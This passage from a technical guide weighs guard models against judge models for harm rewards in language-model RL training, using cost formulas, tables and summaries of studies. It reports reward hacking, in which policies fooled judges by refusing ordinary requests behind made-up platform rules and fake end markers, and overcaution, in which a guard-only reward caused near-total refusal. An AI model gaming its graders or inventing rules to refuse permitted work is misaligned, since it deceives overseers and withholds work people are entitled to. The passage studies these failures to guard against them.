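If the guard still ranks rollouts correctly but its scores are too high or too low, refitting the two calibration numbers is enough. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that about 100 labels brought their grader to its best quality, but their data had many correct and many incorrect answers. Harmful rollouts are rare, so a harm calibration needs perhaps 100 harmful examples, weighted so that the fit reflects their actual frequency.

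Calibration cannot help when the guard gives harmful rollouts lower scores than harmless ones, because Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores. The guard then needs retraining on the harmful rollouts it missed, along with similar harmless ones so that it does not just learn to flag their style. In the study of over-optimization, training the weakest reward model on labels from the stronger one raised their agreement from 73.6% to 85.7%. Until the new guard is ready, the cascade can escalate every rollout on the affected topic.

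*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) goes further and updates the reward model at every training step, using the policy's current responses. This keeps the grader up to date with the policy, but a harm grader that learns from its own scores could reinforce its own mistakes. Occasional retraining on labels from people and the judge is safer, and the developer can audit the guard while it stays fixed between updates.

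A new guard also changes the reward. The developer should calibrate it against the judge before using it, switch guards between training steps so that no group mixes old and new scores, and discard any stored scores from the old guard. The misses used for retraining cannot show whether the new guard works, so the developer has to restart the audit count from zero with fresh rollouts.

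## Dividing a fixed budget between more rollouts and better grading

Every judge call, audits included, uses compute that could have produced more rollouts. If generating and training on one rollout costs c and grading it costs g, a budget B pays for

$$n = \frac{B}{c+g}$$

rollouts. A small guard leaves room for more rollouts, and a judge gives each one a more accurate score.

The trade is easiest to calculate for estimating the policy's mean reward. True rewards vary between rollouts with variance σ². The grader adds a random error with variance τ² and a systematic error, or bias, b. The expected squared error of the estimate is

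$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{n} = b^2 + \frac{(\sigma^2+\tau^2)(c+g)}{B} .$$

More rollouts shrink the second term but leave b² unchanged. In the example below, a rollout uses 1 unit of compute, a guard call 0.1 and a judge call 2. The budget is 3,300 units and the rollout variance is 1.

| | Guard | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of one graded rollout | 1.1 | 3 |
| Rollouts | 3,000 | 1,100 |
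| Variance of the grader's random error | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Squared error from chance | 1.5/3,000 = 0.0005 | 1.1/1,100 = 0.0010 |

An unbiased judge gives the better estimate whenever the guard's squared bias, b², exceeds 0.0005. This corresponds to a bias of about 0.022, only 2% of the standard deviation of the rewards. If the judge is biased too, its squared bias has to be at least 0.0005 smaller than the guard's for it to give the better estimate.

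The break-even bias in this example is √(1.65/B), so it falls as the budget grows. It is 0.007 with ten times the budget and 0.0022 with a hundred times. Systematic errors, unlike random ones, do not average out over training steps, so a bias that looks harmless in one batch can matter over a run. The relevant budget is therefore closer to that of a long stretch of training than to that of one step.

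The judge is also the better choice when rollouts take a lot of compute. If a rollout takes 10 units of compute, the budget covers 327 rollouts with the guard or 275 with the judge. The judge's lower random error then outweighs the lost rollouts, even if the guard has no bias. With these variances, the judge becomes the better choice once a rollout takes about 2.5 times as much compute as a judge call. The judge in the earlier examples uses 1.78 GPU-seconds per call, so the threshold is about 4.5 GPU-seconds per rollout. Long agent trajectories can easily exceed this, while short chat answers usually take less.

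### From mean rewards to policy updates

This model is simplified, because training needs an update direction, not an estimate of the mean reward. Subtracting the group's baseline removes any constant bias, so in training b stands for the part of the guard's error that differs between rollouts, such as a tendency to underrate dangerous instructions presented as fiction.

The structure does carry over. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write the error of a policy gradient as squared bias plus variance divided by batch size. They also give an approximation for how well an update points in the right direction:

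$$\text{expected cosine} \approx \frac{a}{\sqrt{1+\nu/n}} .$$

Here a is the cosine between the average update and the correct one, and ν measures how noisy the updates are. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction. Larger batches can bring an update's cosine with the correct one close to a but never above it.

Suppose the alignment a is 0.90 with a guard and 0.97 with a judge, and ν is 1,000 for both. With 3,000 rollouts for the guard and 1,100 for the judge, as in the example, the expected cosines are 0.78 and 0.70. With ten times as many rollouts for each, they are 0.89 and 0.93, so the judge is ahead. Wei and colleagues tested the approximation on simulated control tasks, where its median error was at most 0.015. The bias in their tests came from a critic, so applying the formula to a biased grader is an extrapolation.

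### Combining the two graders

A developer can also run the guard on every rollout and use randomly chosen judge calls to correct its bias on average, as in the audits described earlier. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive how often to buy the expensive rating. Their formula treats the texts as free. Adding the cost of generating a rollout gives the judging probability

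$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c+g_{\text{guard}}}{g_{\text{judge}}} \cdot \frac{D}{V-D}} ,$$

where V is the variance of the judge's scores and D is the average squared difference between the two graders' scores.

In the example, V is 1.1 and D is about 0.6 if the graders' random errors are independent. The formula gives a judging rate of 81% and a squared error of 0.00102, slightly worse than running the judge alone on every rollout, because the judge has to correct the noisy guard so often. If the variance of the guard's random error were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the best rate would be 35%. The budget would then cover about 1,830 rollouts, with a squared error of 0.0008 and no bias relative to the judge. The mixed plan is therefore worthwhile only if the guard already agrees closely with the judge.

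### When harm is rare

The model assumes that the batch contains the behavior the developer wants to change. If one rollout in 1,000 is harmful, a batch of 512 contains at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{512} \approx 40\% .$$

Most batches of that size would teach the policy nothing directly about harm. A batch is even less likely to contain a harmful answer when harm is concentrated in a few prompts. If 1% of prompts produce harmful answers a tenth of the time and the rest never do, the overall rate is the same, but a batch of 64 prompts with eight rollouts each has only a 31% chance of containing a harmful answer.

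The next table compares three remedies, using the compute figures from the example and treating rollouts as independent. The guard catches 80% of harmful rollouts and flags 2% of harmless ones, while the judge catches 95% and flags 0.2%. The provocative prompts lead to harm in 2% of rollouts.

| Plan | Cost | Harmful rollouts caught, on average | Chance of catching any | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
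| 512 ordinary rollouts, guard | 563 | 0.4 | 34% | 10 |
| 2,048 ordinary rollouts, guard | 2,253 | 1.6 | 81% | 41 |
| 512 ordinary rollouts, judge | 1,536 | 0.5 | 39% | 1 |
| 512 rollouts on provocative prompts, guard | 563 | 8 | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 512 rollouts on provocative prompts, judge | 1,536 | 10 | over 99.9% | 1 |

Choosing prompts that provoke harm is by far the best use of the budget, because it adds harmful rollouts without adding compute. Quadrupling the batch also helps, but it quadruples the false alarms. The judge mainly helps by removing false alarms. It barely raises the chance of catching harm in ordinary traffic, because no grader can find harm that the policy did not produce.

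Provocative prompts shift training away from ordinary use, a drawback the table doesn't include. The batch therefore also needs harmless prompts that resemble the provocative ones. Otherwise the policy can earn the reward by refusing every prompt on the topic.

As training succeeds, even provocative prompts produce less harm. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the policy samples it. In a toy experiment, they trained a small model to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability of a list of offensive words. RLOO and PPO reduced that probability quickly at first but then made little further progress.

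RePULSe, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, trains a second model to produce low-scoring outputs that the policy is fairly likely to write, then trains the policy to make them less likely. In the toy experiment, the probability of bad outputs kept falling, to a much lower level than with the other methods, and average reward was nearly the same. Each step takes about twice as much compute, so Zhao and colleagues gave RePULSe half as many updates in the comparison. A harm grader for this method needs few false alarms, because a model that searches for bad scores will also find harmless text that the grader wrongly scores as harmful.

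### How few rollouts decide a tail objective

A tail objective makes the shortage worse. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one for preference training, where α is the share of responses in the tail. With α = 1% and a batch of 512, the tail contains about five rollouts. The guard in the table raises ten false alarms in an ordinary batch, so false alarms could make up the entire tail.

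*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that sample efficiency falls by a factor of 1/α compared with ordinary training, or 100 in this case. According to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), the usual method also has "blindness to success", because it discards the good rollouts and cannot learn from them. *Return Capping* (2025) proposes keeping every rollout and capping rewards at a threshold. With a harm reward, all sufficiently mild answers would then score the same, but training could still contrast them with the harmful ones.

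With a tail objective, adding rollouts does not correct for a noisy grader, because picking the worst scores also picks the largest errors, which turns random error into systematic error. If true severity and grading errors are both normally distributed with the variances in the example, guard error accounts for a third of a tail rollout's apparent excess severity, and judge error for one eleventh. These shares do not depend on batch size, so a tail objective justifies spending more on grading than the mean-reward model does.

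### A guard as the safety reward

The Qwen team used its own guard to train Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a safer version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two rewards. The guard-only reward is 1 if Qwen3Guard-4B labels both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward is a helpfulness model's score, capped at −10 for unsafe output and at −5 for a refusal.

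To provoke harm, the team chose prompts from the harmful part of a jailbreak dataset. To avoid rewarding tricks that worked only on Qwen3Guard, it tested the results with a different guard, WildGuard, and with the much larger Qwen3-235B as a judge. The table gives the results without step-by-step reasoning.

| Reward | Safe, according to the judge | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals | Wins on Arena-Hard v2 |
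| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

With the guard-only reward, the policy learned to refuse almost everything. The hybrid reward avoided this and still made the policy much safer, so a small guard can provide a useful harm reward. However, in reasoning mode, the score of the model trained with the hybrid reward fell from 55.9% to 51.2% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

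The two safety columns are harder to reconcile. Hybrid training cut the share of unsafe answers by a factor of 19 according to WildGuard, from 35.3% to 1.9%, but only by a factor of four according to the judge, from 52.5% to 13.5%. This gap would be expected if the policy drifted towards harmful answers that guards tend to miss. But the judge was stricter from the start, and it may be flagging borderline answers that both guards allow. Human labels on a few hundred of the disputed answers would help show which explanation is right. No run used a judge as the reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much a better grader would have helped.

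### What stronger judges bought

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues from Yale and Meta varied the judge and kept the rest of the training setup the same. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the "gold standard", trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, and then used those judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The scores measured general quality, with harmlessness as one of several criteria.

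Policies trained with judges that gave a score without reasoning reached nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their gold-standard scores rose and then fell. This happened at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model did not prevent the fall.

The gold-standard scores kept rising with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The difference was hard to predict from the judges' accuracy on a fixed test set. Agreement in the table is 100 times Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

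| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold-standard score of the policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a written rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | fell by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
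| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

The 14B judge with rubrics failed despite having the highest agreement, while the 4B reasoning judge succeeded with almost the lowest agreement. Bias measured on old responses is therefore a poor guide to the bias that a policy will exploit. Longer reasoning also helped. An 8B judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning led to more exploitation than one that wrote 200, and neither produced policies as strong as those trained with the judge that wrote 980.

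But the best policies got their scores by deceiving the judges. Liu and colleagues checked more than 100 outputs from the Llama 3.1 8B policy and found the same pattern in all of them. When asked for an essay on good habits, for instance, the policy refused and cited a platform rule. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, praised its own refusal, and made up a detailed rule that banned exactly this request.

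The routine also worked on stronger judges. Gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it after several changes to the judge's instructions. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1. The small reasoning judges had probably learned some of the gold standard's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the gold standard.

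The extra accuracy took about 3,840 GPU-hours of judging. The default setup ran for about 120 hours, with 32 A100 GPUs training the policy and another 32 running the reasoning judge. The run avoided the simplest kind of reward hacking but developed a subtler kind that only people noticed. The budget example assumed an unbiased judge, which is at best a fair approximation early in a run. For a harm reward, the made-up refusals would be harmless, so the helpfulness grader would have to penalize them, and the same text could fool that grader too.

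### Group size

Including grading, a group of G rollouts uses G(c + g) units of compute. A developer who replaces the guard in the example with the judge has to cut the group size, the number of prompts or the number of updates to 37% of what it was.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours studying this three-way choice for mathematics. The best group size rose with the total number of rollouts and then levelled off. In one setup, groups of 512 remained the best even when they tried 2,048. The number of prompts per batch mattered less, within a moderate range. They counted only the compute used for rollouts, so their results correspond to a grader that uses almost none. A judge that needs a lot of compute leaves less of the budget for rollouts, which points to smaller groups.

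When harm is rare, group size matters even less than the total. Suppose a prompt leads to harm 5% of the time.

| Group size | Chance that the group contains both harmful and harmless rollouts | Rollouts per such group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 19% | 22 |
| 8 | 34% | 24 |
| 16 | 56% | 29 |
| 32 | 81% | 40 |

Small groups spread over more prompts produce more of these informative groups for the same compute. The number of harmful rollouts per unit of compute is the same at every group size, but large groups often contain two or more, so fewer groups contain any. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, found similar learning curves for 128 prompts with groups of eight and 64 prompts with groups of 16. In training on mathematics, the total number of responses per update mattered more than how they were divided. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues,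 in *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, separate the noise between prompts from the noise within them. Extra rollouts for the same prompt can reduce only the noise within prompts, so very large groups on few prompts still have a drawback.

Li and colleagues also note that a bigger batch saves time only if it increases the rollouts processed per second by a larger factor than the rollouts needed to reach the target. When they scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, larger batches cut training time by up to 29%. When they doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, the run needed 67% more rollouts. Much of the speed gain came from generating more responses at once, so it would disappear if the judge pool were already the bottleneck, as discussed under scheduling.

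### Skipping groups whose scores will agree

If one in 1,000 rollouts is harmful, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no harmful rollouts. Grading those groups teaches the policy almost nothing about harm, but to skip them, the developer has to predict which ones they are.

Before training, the Qwen team generated eight responses to each prompt and removed prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. This saves rollouts and grades, but it removes many prompts that occasionally lead to harm. A prompt with a 5% harm rate has a 66% chance of producing eight safe responses. After eight safe responses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is still 31%. A developer who uses this filter should draw more responses for prompts on severe hazards and retest some of the discarded prompts as the policy changes.

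Another option is to discard uniform groups during training, after generating the rollouts and running at least a first-stage grade. *Each Prompt Matters* argues against this for very large models, whose rollouts take a lot of compute. Shopee's team first removed prompts that smaller models consistently got right, then enlarged its groups, which reduced the share of uniform groups by 17%. About 5% of groups were still uniform after these and other changes. That approach suits mathematics, where success and failure are both common. At a harm rate of one in 1,000, each group would need about 700 rollouts for most groups to be mixed.

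A cascade can skip just the judge calls by sending a group of rollouts to the judge only if the guard's scores differ within the group. Harmful rollouts that the guard misses then go undetected in groups it scores as uniformly safe, so random audits have to cover those groups too.

### Buying grades for some rollouts

CARE, a method from May 2026, chooses which labels to buy during training. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested it on mathematics, with a smaller test on logic puzzles. The free label for each problem is the most common answer among the policy's own rollouts, and the expensive label is the correct answer. They measure the value of a correction by how much it would change the group's advantages:

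$$\text{gap} = \lVert A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{free}} \rVert .$$

This idea is useful for harm rewards. If a guard overrates all four rollouts by the same amount, the advantages do not change, so the gap is zero and a judge call would be wasted. In the cleaning-products example, scoring only the dangerous answer too low produces a gap of 0.92 without normalization.

The gap is unknown until the correct label arrives, so CARE trains two small classifiers on the policy's internal states and simple statistics of the group. One predicts whether the free label is right. The other predicts the gap for labels that look unreliable. CARE keeps the reliable free labels, buys correct labels for the problems with the largest predicted gaps, and drops the remaining problems from the update. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when CARE buys 20% of the labels.

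| Policy | All free labels | 20% bought at random | 20% bought by CARE | All correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4B | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Buying labels at random barely helped, because the wrong free labels stayed in training. Even a method that knew the true gaps reached only 39.5% with the 8B policy, since it also kept the remaining free labels. Dropping doubtful problems was therefore an important part of CARE's success, and it shortened each training step by 21%. With the 1.7B policy, buying 40% of the labels was enough to match training on all of them.

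In the budget example, running the guard on every rollout and the judge on 20% of them uses 1.5 units of compute per rollout. This allows 2,200 rollouts, twice as many as judging them all. However, in mathematics one correct answer is enough to grade a whole group, while a harm judge has to read every rollout. Dropping groups is also riskier with a harm reward, because if the software discards a group when it suspects that the guard missed something, the policy gets no training signal against that harmful answer. Suspected misses should go to the judge first, even if that exceeds the planned budget for the step.

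### A critic in place of more rollouts

A critic reduces noise by predicting the reward at each point in a response, so training can credit individual steps. Wei and colleagues at Scale AI compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. For an agent working in a computer terminal, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 rollouts, all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO used 18 to 29% less compute. GRPO generally needed larger batches to catch up when tasks were harder or trajectories were longer. The agent results come from one training seed, so small differences mean little.

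The rewards in those language-model runs came from tests and answer checks. If a large judge graded the rollouts instead, the case for a critic would be stronger, because each rollout avoided also avoids a judge call. PPO's smaller batches needed 76,800 fewer rollouts over the 200 updates. At 1.78 GPU-seconds per judge call, avoiding those calls would save another 38 GPU-hours, and more for trajectories much longer than 1,500 tokens.

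A critic cannot correct a grader's bias, because it learns from the same scores. It may also do badly when harm is rare. If one rollout in 1,000 is harmful, the critic can predict "harmless" every time and almost always be right, but this gives the policy no extra information about the harmful ones. Critics look most promising for long agent tasks where harm is fairly common in training and the budget allows only small batches.

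### Choosing where to spend

The choice depends on the ratio of compute per rollout to compute per judge call, the harm rate on the training prompts, and the guard's bias, which the random audits measure. In the table below, bias is "low" if it is under the break-even value that the budget formula gives for the run's own compute figures and variances, and "high" if it is over. For a tail objective, the high-bias rows are the safer choice even if the measured bias is low.

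| Rollout cost | Harm rate in training | Measured guard bias | Where to spend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less than about 2.5 judge calls | 1% or more | Low | Guard on everything, more rollouts, a small random audit |
| Less than about 2.5 judge calls | 1% or more | High | Recalibrate or retrain the guard, and judge the groups where a correction would change the advantages most |
| Less than about 2.5 judge calls | Well below 1% | Low | Prompts that provoke harm, then larger batches with the guard |
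| Less than about 2.5 judge calls | Well below 1% | High | Prompts that provoke harm, a judge on all flagged rollouts, and more audits of the rest |
| More than about 2.5 judge calls | 1% or more | Low or high | Judge on everything, and a critic if batches are small |
| More than about 2.5 judge calls | Well below 1% | Low or high | Tasks that provoke harm, with a judge on everything |
| Any | Any | Not yet measured | An audit of the starting policy before choosing a row |
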